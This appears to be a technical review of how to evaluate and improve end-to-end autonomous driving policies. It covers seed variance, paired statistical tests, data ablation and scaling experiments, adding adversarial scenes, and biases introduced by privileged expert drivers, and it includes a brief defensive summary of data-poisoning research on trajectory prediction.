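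The same policies differed much more when scored on each type of scene separately. The gap between seeds could exceed 10 points in closed loop, compared with about 2 points in open loop. Small samples explain some of this. Two of the 14 scene types contain only 14 and 15 scenes, so a single failure lowers the score for that type by about 7 points. But most types have 70 to 100 scenes, and Li, Liu and colleagues saw large gaps in nearly all of them.

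Their collision counts are the most useful evidence for someone reviewing a retrained policy. Two Pluto policies trained from different seeds collided in 42 and 43 scenes, but only 23 of those scenes were the same. Changing the seed produced about 20 new failures and removed about 20 old ones, as one would expect if the recordings leave the policy underspecified. So if a retrained policy fails scenes that the old one passed, that is not by itself evidence that the new data made the policy worse.

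The choice of checkpoint also affects the score. The best Pluto checkpoint came from epoch 23 with replayed traffic and from epoch 18 with reacting traffic. Researchers who use nuPlan often choose the checkpoint using the same scenes on which they report results. When Li, Liu and colleagues used separate scenes to choose it, three of the four choices stayed the same, but the fourth policy scored 88.7 instead of 89.8. That 1.1-point difference is larger than the whole range between seeds with replayed traffic.

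*MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports Bench2Drive results for each training seed. Its method changes how much weight a planner gives to evidence from earlier camera frames. Over three seeds, MOVER's driving scores were 96.6, 95.8 and 97.1, while those of an older planner, ResWorld, were 89.5, 87.4 and 89.3. Each score comes from one evaluation on the 220 routes, so the differences between seeds combine variation from training and from the simulator.

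The spread is smaller still on NAVSIM. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained their planner five times from scratch and got PDM scores between 92.2 and 92.9.

| Policy | Test | Trainings | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, trained by Behl and colleagues | NoCrash, 150 drives | 5 | 17–34% success | 6.2 |
| ResWorld | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | 3 | 87.4–89.5 driving score | 1.15 |
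| MOVER | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | 3 | 95.8–97.1 driving score | 0.65 |
| Pluto | nuPlan, 1,118 scenes, reacting traffic | 4 | 79.3–81.6 | 1.0 |
| Pluto | nuPlan, 1,118 scenes, replayed traffic | 4 | 89.3–90.3 | 0.4 |
| ExecDiffuser | NAVSIM | 5 | 92.2–92.9 PDM score | 0.29 |

### Why the spread differs between benchmarks

Much of the difference comes from how far a small error can grow. On NAVSIM the policy plans only once per scene, so slightly different paths from two seeds usually get nearly the same score. In nuPlan the policy keeps replanning, and small differences can build up. If the other cars also react, a small difference in driving can change the whole scene, which may be why the scores of the same four Pluto policies were more than twice as far apart with reacting traffic. CARLA routes can last longer than nuPlan's 15-second runs, and the simulator adds its own randomness.

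A single failure changes the average score less when there are more tests. A vehicle collision that takes 40 points off one route's score lowers the average by 4 points on Klingner's ten routes, but by 0.18 points on Bench2Drive's 220. Scores close to the maximum also have less room to vary. For a pass-or-fail test with success probability $p$, the variance of one drive is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and 0.09 at 90%.

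A team therefore can't apply the spread measured on one benchmark to another, or the spread measured for a strong policy to a weak one. A small spread also doesn't make a benchmark better at detecting harm. If deleting some recordings leaves a policy unable to correct its own drift, its NAVSIM score may barely change, because drift can't build up in that benchmark.

These standard deviations are rough estimates. With three training runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For MOVER's measured value of 0.65, the interval is 0.3 to 4.1.

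### Splitting the variance by source

To find out how much of the spread comes from training and how much from the simulator, a team has to repeat both:

1. Fix a rule for choosing the checkpoint before looking at any test result, using validation routes that do not appear in the test.
2. Train $m$ policies on the unchanged data, each with a different seed, and apply the rule to every run.
3. Drive each chosen policy $k$ times over the same test routes.
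4. Calculate $W$, the variance among the $k$ scores of one policy, averaged over all policies, and $B$, the variance among the $m$ policy averages.

The two components are then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{sim}} = W, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{train}} = B - \frac{W}{k}.$$

The subtraction removes the simulator noise that remains in each policy's average. If the result is negative, the team has detected no training variance beyond that noise. The training component includes the choice of checkpoint, since the rule for choosing it is part of how the team makes a policy. To measure the checkpoint's share separately, the team can score several neighbouring checkpoints from each run and split the variance again in the same way.

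The five trainings by Behl and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. Each policy made 150 test drives. Given their success rates, luck in individual drives would produce a standard deviation of at most about 3.4 points in the overall score. The observed value was 6.2, so the training component was at least

$$\sqrt{6.2^2 - 3.4^2} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

This helps to decide where to spend computing time. The average over all runs has variance

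$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sim}}}{mk}.$$

With these numbers, testing one policy ten times gives an average with a standard error of 5.3 points, while testing ten separately trained policies once each gives 2.0 points for the same number of test drives. Extra test drives can't average out the random variation between training runs. Training ten policies costs more, though, and for a large model that may be the main expense.

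The same variances show how many trainings a comparison needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between trainings, including whatever simulator noise is left, then an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level requires roughly

$$m \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

trainings on each version of the data. For a policy that varies like ResWorld, finding a 2-point drop in driving score takes five or six trainings per version. For one that varies like CILRS, finding a 5-point drop in success rate takes about 25. The formula is slightly optimistic when $m$ is small.

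### Comparing two policies on the same routes

With seed 0, ResWorld completed 172 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes successfully, a success rate of 78.2%. If the routes were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, the 95% interval would be

$$0.782 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.782 \times 0.218}{220}} = 0.782 \pm 0.055,$$

or about 73 to 84%. This comes from sampling alone, for one fixed policy. It also concerns routes like the benchmark's, whereas crash rates on public roads need separate statistics.

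ResWorld's other two seeds succeeded on 167 and 171 routes. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.2 points, less than half the 2.8 points that the formula gives for sampling. All three policies drove the same 220 routes, and many of those are probably easy for every seed or too hard for every seed, which would keep the spread small. The interval of ±5.5 points describes how the result might change on other routes, which the spread between seeds on these 220 doesn't measure.

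For the same reason, a test that treats two policies' results as independent wastes information. Under such a test, a change would be significant only if it reached about 7.7 points, or 17 routes. A paired test, here the exact form of McNemar's test, uses only the routes where the outcomes differ. If the policies are equally good, each of those routes is as likely to favour one as the other, so the probability of any given split is the same as for tosses of a fair coin.

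Suppose a retrained policy succeeds on 163 routes, nine fewer than before. If it lost 12 routes and gained 3, the test gives p = 0.035. If it lost 25 and gained 16, the net loss is the same, but p is about 0.21. The two success rates alone don't show this difference, so a report should also include the number of routes lost and the number gained.

Collision counts are usually so small that even large relative changes prove little. On nuScenes, a collection of real recordings used for open-loop tests, the planned paths of Li, Jiang and colleagues overlapped another road user 18 times with MOVER and 29 times with the equal-weight version of the same planner. That is a reduction of 38%. If both planners were equally likely to cause each of the 47 collisions, a split at least this uneven would still occur 14% of the time:

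$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{18}\binom{47}{i}\,0.5^{47} \approx 0.14.$$

The evidence is actually weaker, as they point out, because one plan can count as a collision at one, two and three seconds, and neighbouring frames show the same scene. Even if the 47 collisions were independent, the split would have to reach 16 to 31 for p to fall below 0.05. Twice as much data with the same proportions, 36 to 58, would give a p of about 0.03.

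For scores that are not simply pass or fail, a paired bootstrap serves the same purpose. The team draws scenes at random with replacement, keeps both policies' results for each scene together, recalculates the difference in score, and repeats this thousands of times. Pei and colleagues did this 10,000 times on nuPlan, resampling whole scenes instead of the roughly 100 planning moments within each one. Moments from the same scene are not independent, so resampling them individually would make the interval far too narrow. In one comparison they detected a drop of only 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.34.

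That interval accounts for the choice of scenes, but it is based on the same five training runs. New seeds could still change the result, though Pei and colleagues add that it moved in the same direction for all five seeds. McNemar's test has the same limitation when it compares one old policy with one retrained policy. It can show that the two networks drive differently, but networks trained on identical data with different seeds may also drive differently.

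To attribute a difference to the data, the team has to treat each training run as a single observation, and three runs can establish little. MOVER beat the equal-weight version on Bench2Drive with all three seeds, by 0.36, 0.35 and 1.10 points of driving score. The average gain is 0.60, but its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 1.67. A test that considers only which policy won can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, and it takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05.

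Pairing still lowered the standard error of the gain, from 0.44 to 0.25 points. Every policy in that experiment scored lowest with seed 1, possibly because they shared simulator conditions, and subtracting within pairs removes such common effects. A team comparing an edited dataset with the original can pair its runs by matching routes and simulator settings. Matching the training seed may help less, because the same seed produces a different sequence of training examples once recordings have been added or removed.

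## Removing, adding and reweighting training data to see what changes

Once a team knows how much a policy's score varies when only the random seed changes, it can change the training data and check whether the score changes by more than that. It might remove all junction driving, keep only a tenth of the recordings, add fifty staged near-collisions, or double the share of night driving.

### Designing a data experiment

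It is hard to change only one thing in these experiments. Suppose a team deletes all 100,000 frames of junction driving from a set of a million and trains for ten passes, as before. The new policy is trained without junctions, but also on 10% less data and, because each pass is shorter, with 10% fewer weight updates. Any of these differences could raise the collision rate.

The remedy is a control set from which the team removes 100,000 frames at random. It has the same size and gives the same number of updates, so the effect of the junctions is

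$$\Delta = \bar S(\text{random removal}) - \bar S(\text{junctions removed}),$$

where each $\bar S$ is an average over several training runs. The random removal should take out whole stretches of driving about as long as a junction crossing. Single frames have near-copies on either side, so deleting them removes almost no information. The team should also draw a new random removal for each run, because otherwise one unlucky draw would affect every control.

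| Change to the data | What it can show | Controls, each with several seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one type of situation | Whether a skill depends on those recordings | Random removal of the same size, same number of updates |
| Shrink the whole set | How much the score depends on quantity | Same proportions of each situation, trained once with equal passes and once with equal updates |
| Add rare cases | Whether they help, and in which situations | Same number of ordinary scenes added, and the old data trained for the same extra updates |
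| Change the proportions | What the policy gains in one situation and loses in others | Same total size, same number of updates, separate scores for each situation |

A hold-out experiment (the first row) gives strong evidence that the junction recordings mattered if failures rise in junction tests and nowhere else. If nothing changes, the recordings may still have mattered. A policy can learn the same skill from either of two batches, so removing one does no harm but removing both ruins the policy. The same design works for a planner that engineers use to compute a risk metric, such as planner KL divergence, except that the outcome is the metric's result.

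When a training set shrinks a lot, the results can depend on whether the number of passes or the number of updates is held fixed. The choice hardly matters for a deletion of 1%. With a tenth of the data and the same number of passes, the policy gets a tenth of the updates and may be undertrained. With the same number of updates, it sees every frame ten times as often and may memorise it. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) chose a compromise in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained for 20 passes on their smallest set, 16 hours of driving, and for 2 passes on the largest, 8,192 hours, so the largest set had 512 times the data and about 51 times the training.

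The proportions of a dataset add up to one, so raising one lowers others. Raising junctions from 10% to 20% of the data cuts the share of everything else by a ninth, and if the policy then gets worse on motorways, that cut may be the cause.

These experiments take many training runs. Detecting a 2-point difference with a policy like ResWorld takes five or six runs per version of the data, so comparing four mixtures takes more than 20. Fine-tuning an existing policy on the new data takes much less compute. But if every run starts from the same checkpoint, the spread between runs doesn't include the variation from the original training.

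### More recordings of the same kind

Early results gave reason to doubt that more data alone makes a policy safer. In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues trained on up to 100 hours of CARLA driving and got their best results in most conditions with 10 hours. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein and colleagues (2022) found that a planner trained on 10% of the recordings from a real fleet drove as well as one trained on all of them. When they favoured difficult situations in choosing the 10%, collisions fell by 15% compared with training on everything.

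Scaling studies ask the question more systematically. They train the same kind of policy on larger and larger sets and fit a curve to the results. A common form is

$$y = \varepsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c},$$

where $y$ is the error, $x$ the amount of data, $c$ a negative exponent and $\varepsilon_\infty$ the error that would remain with unlimited data. Naumann and colleagues, who worked at NVIDIA, fitted this curve to a camera-based policy. The error was the distance between the planned and recorded positions after three seconds, scaled so that the smallest training set gives 1. With $x$ in hours, they found $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.543$, $\beta = 1.358$ and $c = -0.396$.

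According to this curve, the error falls 16%, from 0.69 at 256 hours of training data to 0.58 at 8,192 hours. In NVIDIA's simulator, however, training on more than 256 hours brought no further improvement, and the policies still drove only about a kilometre on average before leaving the drivable area. The test consisted of two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task is to stay in the lane. About 92% of the training data showed lane keeping, so a shortage of relevant examples is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

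Naumann and colleagues attributed the stall partly to covariate shift. They altered the training images to look more like the simulator's and enlarged part of the network, but neither change helped. Two scenarios are a narrow basis for a general claim, but anyone tracking only the imitation error would have expected steady progress.

According to the curve, lowering the error by another 5% would take about 273,000 more hours of driving, and unlimited data would lower it by less than 7%. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because a fit to the smaller training sets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that took 8,192. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so some of the limit came from the model.

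Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, measured collisions directly. They trained behaviour-cloned policies on up to about 90,000 real nine-second scenes, with three seeds per set size. These policies received the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, and the scenes contained no traffic lights. Collision and off-road rates fell as scenes were added, then levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. Policies that learned from reward had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes, which suggests that something other than a lack of scenes limited behaviour cloning.

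To find out what the policies had learned from the extra data, Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict other vehicles' future positions from the network's activations. With more data, the policies got better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared in the activations too late. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, even though an emptier road should be easier. The policies had evidently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for something else, much like the shortcuts de Haan and colleagues described.

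In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result from Waymo. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 2,000 times as much as Jeon and colleagues had. Imitation error fell as a power law of the total computation used for training, and closed-loop results improved as it fell.

| Study | Largest training set | Imitation measures | Closed-loop safety |
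|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Error kept falling | Distance between failures stalled after 256 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | About 225 hours | Levelled off | Collisions levelled off after about 50 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Error kept falling | Kept improving with computation |

The Waymo study enlarged the model together with the data. Its best allocation of ten times more computation makes the model about 4.3 times larger and increases the dataset by a smaller factor. Waymo also filtered its recordings for variety, removed duplicates, and gave its model tracked objects and maps. It is unclear which of these differences kept the closed-loop results improving. Safety can evidently improve smoothly with scale, but adding recordings to an unchanged model has not reliably produced that improvement. A team that adds fleet data and sees a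 lower validation loss therefore still needs to measure collisions.

### Adding dangerous scenes

Researchers can add the situations that ordinary driving lacks instead of collecting more of everything. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) took an agent trained in ordinary CARLA traffic and changed the movements of nearby vehicles until the agent crashed. A privileged rule-based expert then drove the same scenes safely. After fine-tuning on the expert's driving, the agent had fewer collisions in new scenes of this kind and in hand-designed tests.

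Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, did something similar for planners that use camera images. They first looked at why the planner DiffusionDrive crashed in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic versions of real scenes in which another vehicle is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. In 95.9% of the collisions the planner had detected the other vehicle, so the fault lay in planning. They then built training scenes for each planner in four steps:

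1. They copied the part of the network that plans the path and put a small adapter in front of it, so that it could work from exact positions instead of images. Searching for dangerous scenes then required no rendering, which costs about 1.4 GPU-hours per scene.
2. They adjusted another vehicle's steering and acceleration until its path met the one the copied planner would choose. The search favoured variety in timing and angle, so that the scenes would not all be the same attack.
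3. For each scene they calculated an escape path that kept at least four metres from the other vehicle after a one-second reaction time. If no such path existed, they discarded the scene, which happened 15% of the time.
4. They rendered 50 scenes as video and fine-tuned the planning layers on these scenes mixed with ordinary nuScenes data. By repeating each scene eight times, they raised its kind to about 13.6% of the training samples.

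For comparison, they fine-tuned the same planners on 50 scenes of other kinds, using the same renderer and training recipe. The table gives collision rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs where reported.

| Scenes added | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, nuScenes | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released planner) | 28.0 | 0.094 | 37.5 | 0.079 |
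| Recovery from the planner's own deviations | 23.8 ± 2.5 | 0.114 ± 0.006 | 34.7 ± 3.7 | 0.090 ± 0.006 |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9 ± 1.0 | 0.116 ± 0.014 | 34.3 ± 1.5 | 0.095 ± 0.016 |
| Near misses aimed at no particular planner | 19.1 ± 0.9 | 0.135 ± 0.029 | 38.8 ± 4.5 | 0.080 ± 0.030 |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7 | – | 30.8 | – |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2 ± 0.8 | 0.088 ± 0.020 | 19.2 ± 4.6 | 0.071 ± 0.008 |

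Adding fifty scenes to the training data roughly halved both planners' NeuroNCAP collision rates but barely changed their open-loop collision rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes. The open-loop rate fell from 0.094 to 0.088 for one planner and from 0.079 to 0.071 for the other, changes no larger than the spread between runs. A team that tested only on nuScenes would have concluded that the new scenes had no effect, and would not have noticed if they were deleted from a later version of the training set.

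The experiment lacks one of the controls in the design table, a run fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary nuScenes data alone, so some of the improvement over the released planner could come from the extra training. That is unlikely to explain much of DiffusionDrive's 18-point drop, because the same recipe with the untargeted near misses left its collision rate at 38.8%. The comparisons between different kinds of added scenes don't depend on the missing run.

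The collision rate depends on the target path attached to a training scene as well as on the scene itself. Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on the scripted hazards with three different kinds of target path. The collision rate was 34.3% with paths from a learned trajectory model, 33.1% with paths that always braked, and 30.8% with escape paths they calculated. These differences are modest given the spread between runs. Replacing the scripted hazards with attacks on DiffusionDrive itself lowered the rate by another 11.6 points.

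Scenes that help one planner may do much less for another, so a team that changes planners can't assume its old collection of difficult scenes will work as well. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 points when it trained on attacks designed for it, but by only 6.7 points when it trained on attacks designed for SparseDrive. SparseDrive got most of its improvement with either set.

Open-loop results on Challenger, which consists of rendered near misses, would have led to choosing the wrong training data. DiffusionDrive had its lowest collision rate there, 0.63%, after training on the untargeted scenes, compared with 1.02% after training on the attacks aimed at it. In closed loop, its collision rate was 38.8% with the untargeted scenes and 19.2% with the attacks. All these results come from two planners and one closed-loop simulator, and every generated scene has one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians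 or cyclists.

Adding collisions to the training data does not always help. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) recorded crashes by the policy TransFuser++ on CARLA Leaderboard routes. Their training set, CARLA-Collide, has 1,044 ten-second collision clips and nearly 47,000 clips of normal driving. They fine-tuned TransFuser++ on this set for five epochs and tested it on 20 long routes in a town not used in training, with three runs per policy.

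| TransFuser++ version | Collisions per km | Route completion (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released policy | 1.647 | 39.29 | 4.442 |
| Fine-tuned on CARLA-Collide | 1.730 | 38.61 | 4.380 |
| Fine-tuned, with a collision-risk signal as extra input | 1.609 | 41.89 | 5.069 |

Fine-tuning alone made no clear difference. The two collision rates correspond to about 161 and 168 collisions per test, and chance could easily produce a gap of seven. When the policy also received a risk estimate from a separate collision detector, the driving score rose by 14%, but collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%. Most of that gain therefore came from the policy getting further along the routes and from a milder overall penalty.

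The difference from the NeuroNCAP result may be due to the examples the policy had to copy. Seyam and colleagues attached a safe path to every dangerous scene. A recording of a policy that crashes contains no such path, so behaviour cloning can't learn the right response from it. The small share of collision clips, only about 2% of CARLA-Collide's training clips, may also have contributed. Koran and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but both are easy to check before collecting more crash recordings.

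### Changing the proportions

Training only on dangerous situations has a drawback. In *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a planner that had already learned from about 50,000 hours of human driving and trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator built from real recordings. They ran the planner through 50,000 clips and built two training sets of 10,000 clips each: a safety set of clips with a high collision risk and an efficiency set of clips in which the planner made poor progress. They then compared training on each set and on a mixture of the two.

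The policy trained only on efficiency clips completed the most routes but became much worse at avoiding collisions. Training only on safety clips had the opposite effect, and the mixture gave the best balance. If the mixture included both sets in full, it had twice as many different clips, which may explain part of its advantage. The experiment also trained policies with reward instead of demonstrations. A policy trained by imitation might respond differently because it copies the expert's compromise between caution and progress instead of finding its own.

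Gao and colleagues also removed clips in which repeated drives earned nearly the same reward, since these give reinforcement learning little to learn from. The share of test drives that covered the full reference distance rose from 66.2% to 72.8%, while the collision rate hardly changed, from 34.0% to 33.7%. The gain in progress may be partly noise. When the car followed each plan for 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps before choosing another, the same measure was 70.1%, 60.4%, 72.8% and 74.4%, respectively. This uneven pattern suggests that single training runs can differ by several points by chance.

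Driving datasets contain too many kinds of situation for researchers to try every mixture. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, automated the search for a good mixture with a system called AutoScale. They kept about 85,000 real NAVSIM scenes fixed and chose which synthetic scenes to add from a pool of more than 360,000. AutoScale divides the scenes into 64 groups by similarity, trains a policy, scores it on each group and shifts the mixture towards groups where more data should help. It repeats this for five rounds.

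To predict the effect of a new mixture, the system fits a simple model to the earlier rounds:

$$\Delta s_k = \sum_j R_{kj}\,\beta_j\,\Delta \log w_j + \gamma \sum_j R_{kj}\,\Delta r_j.$$

Here $s_k$ is the policy's score on group $k$, $w_j$ is group $j$'s share of the training data, and $r_j$ is the synthetic portion of group $j$. $R_{kj}$ measures how similar groups $k$ and $j$ are, so data from one kind of junction can improve the score on another. The fitted numbers $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ describe how much extra data helps. Because of the logarithm, raising a group from 1% to 2% of the data has the same predicted effect as raising it from 10% to 20%, but requires only a tenth as many additional scenes.

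The model is fitted to very little data. In its first use, two training runs supply 64 score differences for 65 unknowns, and each difference contains ordinary training noise. Averaging the last ten checkpoints of a run, as Ruan and colleagues did, reduces the noise from the choice of checkpoint but not from the seed. The fitted values are therefore more useful as a guide for the next round than as estimates of each group's contribution.

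They tested the mixtures on a difficult set from NAVSIM's second version, which uses an extended PDM score:

| Training data | TransFuser | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 real scenes | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| plus 147,000 synthetic recovery scenes, unselected | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| plus 237,000 synthetic planner-driven scenes, unselected | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| plus 50,000 selected synthetic scenes | 31.5 | 32.4 |
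| plus 100,000 selected synthetic scenes | 33.3 | 33.5 |

The most informative control, run for DiffusionDrive, added 50,000 synthetic scenes drawn uniformly from the pool and scored 29.5. Adding unselected scenes therefore raised the score by 2.0 points, and using selected scenes instead raised it by another 2.9. On NAVSIM's ordinary test set, 100,000 selected scenes did about as well as 237,000 unselected ones.

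A planner's total score can rise while its safety subscores fall. When DiffusionDrive was trained with 100,000 selected scenes instead of 50,000, its total rose by 1.1 points, but its collision subscore on the synthetic follow-up scenes fell from 87.8 to 83.4 (higher is better) and its time-to-collision subscore fell from 82.2 to 77.4. These declines may be chance, because TransFuser's collision subscore rose with the same increase in scenes and no spread between seeds is given for any of the figures. Comfort fell more consistently. For both planners, every mixture with synthetic data lowered the extended comfort subscore on the follow-up scenes from above 70 to below 48.

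### Deliberate tampering

Someone with access to the recordings could also alter them to make a model fail in a chosen situation, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that predict the paths of road users. After training on altered data, a leading model still did well on ordinary scenes, but a particular manoeuvre by another vehicle made it predict a path the attacker had chosen. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, 2023) found that altered examples can look like natural driving and that the attack works without knowledge of the model. Both studies concern prediction models, so they don't show how often a complete driving policy would crash as a result.

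An attacker who targets a rare situation may need to alter very little data. In the earlier example, where cut-ins fill 500 of a million frames, altering every cut-in frame would change 0.05% of the data. Of the defences that Messaoud and colleagues tried, checking whether predicted paths leave the road missed some attacks. Grouping similar training examples so that a person can inspect the unusual ones was more promising. Retraining without a suspect batch reveals tampering only if the test scenes include the manoeuvre that triggers its effect, so a team also needs records of where each batch came from and who edited it.

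## Agents taught by experts that see more than they do

Changing the expert that drives the training routes can change most of the labels, even if every road, weather setting and staged event stays the same. Most sensor-based policies in CARLA learn from a privileged expert, as in *Learning by Cheating*. Early on, better experts produced better students, so researchers mainly tried to raise the expert's driving score. But in *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) compared two experts with nearly the same driving scores and found that the same student policy scored 11.5 points higher on long routes after learning from one than from the other.

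### How the usual expert drives

The expert in most recent CARLA work is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that can handle all 38 scenario types of Leaderboard 2.0. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe how it works:

1. It plans a dense path along the route and shifts the path sideways wherever a staged event requires leaving the lane.
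2. It predicts the movements of other road users for the next two seconds, assuming that they keep their current steering and throttle.
3. It picks the road user it has to follow and proposes a target speed with a standard car-following formula.
4. It simulates its own car at that speed. If the car would overlap another vehicle, it sets the target speed to zero.
5. Controllers convert the path and target speed into steering, throttle and brake.

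These steps rely on exact positions and speeds. PDM-Lite also gets information that no existing perception system could supply. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRL* that it receives the type and parameters of the coming scenario and solves some scenarios with rules written specially for them. A student that copies PDM-Lite therefore has to reproduce some decisions without the information behind them.

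### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Suppose a car passes parked vehicles at 10 m/s, and in 5% of these frames a pedestrian is hidden behind one of them, about to step out. The expert sets its target speed to 0 in those frames and to 10 m/s in the rest. The student's camera shows the same thing in both cases. If training uses squared error, the student's best prediction is the expert's average action given what the student observes:

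$$\hat a(o) = \mathbb{E}[a_E \mid o] = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0 = 9.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

The student slows down by half a metre per second at every parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind it. Even this prediction, which is the best under squared error, leaves an average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 in these frames. More recordings of the same kind can't reduce that error, because the images don't show whether anyone is behind the vehicle. If training uses absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median, and the student doesn't slow down at all.

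The greater danger comes a moment later, when the pedestrian steps into view, say 12 metres ahead. The expert has already slowed to a crawl by then, so the recordings show visible pedestrians only in front of a slow car. The student, however, arrives at 9.5 m/s. It could avoid the collision by braking at 8 m/s², which would stop it in under 6 metres, but the recordings contain no emergency stop from that speed for it to copy.

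An expert that waits until the pedestrian is visible and then brakes hard provides that example. By default, PDM-Lite slowed down for a pedestrian who was going to enter its path, even if a parked vehicle still blocked the view. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted its car-following parameters so that it braked later and more sharply, and stopped about 4 metres short of the pedestrian. In an earlier version of their paper, they compared the two experts on one route. The default expert had lowered its target speed to 4.9 m/s when the pedestrian was hardly visible, while the adjusted expert went from 9.5 m/s to 3.6 m/s later.

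Students trained on the adjusted expert's driving had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions. The expert's own pedestrian collision rate stayed the same, so testing only the expert would not have revealed the effect. Zimmerlin and colleagues report this reduction without collision counts or the spread between seeds, so the figure is rough.

Their policy still failed in a similar way at night. In one test it turned into a street where a pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them, a few frames before the collision. The expert would have braked before the pedestrian appeared in the image. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the student failed to brake because the situation was by then outside its training distribution.

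### The three asymmetries in LEAD

The hidden pedestrian is an example of what Nguyen and colleagues call visibility asymmetry, in which the expert reacts to something outside the student's view. To reduce it, they modified PDM-Lite to ignore road users that the student's camera could not show, given the road users' size, the weather and the time of day. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores traffic lights outside the camera's view. Because the student often can't see speed limit signs, Nguyen and colleagues also capped the expert's speed at the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby traffic.

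The second problem, uncertainty asymmetry, arises because the expert receives exact speeds and can drive with very small safety margins. Say a left turn takes 5 seconds and an oncoming car is 60 metres away. At 11 m/s, the car arrives after 5.5 seconds, so the expert can turn with half a second to spare. At 12.1 m/s, it arrives after 4.96 seconds and would hit the turning car, so the expert waits. A student whose speed estimates are off by 10% can't tell these two situations apart.

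Nguyen and colleagues made the expert more cautious in three ways. It now brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it doesn't predict a collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

Their third asymmetry concerns intent. The expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives only the next target point, which can be up to 200 metres away. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) had found that many CARLA policies steer strongly towards this point, which helps them return to their lane after drifting. But Nguyen and colleagues saw that if the point was in the next lane, the policy steered towards it regardless of traffic, and if the point was behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent.

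For this they changed the student instead of the expert. The baseline student, TransFuser++, used the target point in a small recurrent network at the very end of path planning, where it could easily outweigh the camera's evidence. They removed that network and combined the target point with the sensor data earlier. They then gave the student three points (the previous, current and next) instead of one. These are the driving scores for each step, from three training seeds with one evaluation each:

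| Student and training data | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Same student, trained on LEAD's driving | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Recurrent network removed | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Longest6 v2 consists of 36 CARLA routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long. The first step in the table isolates the effect of the data fairly well, because the student's design, the locations and the amount of data all stayed the same. If the ± values are standard deviations between seeds, the 95% interval for the 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 runs from about 2 to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The last step added only 1.4 points on Longest6 v2, which could easily be chance, though its gain on Bench2Drive is clearer.

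Well over half of the total gain on Longest6 v2 comes from changing the expert, compared with only a quarter of the gain on Bench2Drive. Route length may explain much of this difference, because a Bench2Drive route contains one staged event, while a Longest6 v2 route contains 5 to 21. Suppose a policy finishes every route but hits a vehicle in 20% of events, and each collision multiplies the score by the usual penalty factor of 0.60. If a better expert halves the collision rate, the expected score on a route with one event rises from 92 to 96. On a route with 15 independent events, it rises from 100 × 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 29 to 100 × 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 54. A team that tested only on short routes could easily underestimate how much the choice of expert matters.

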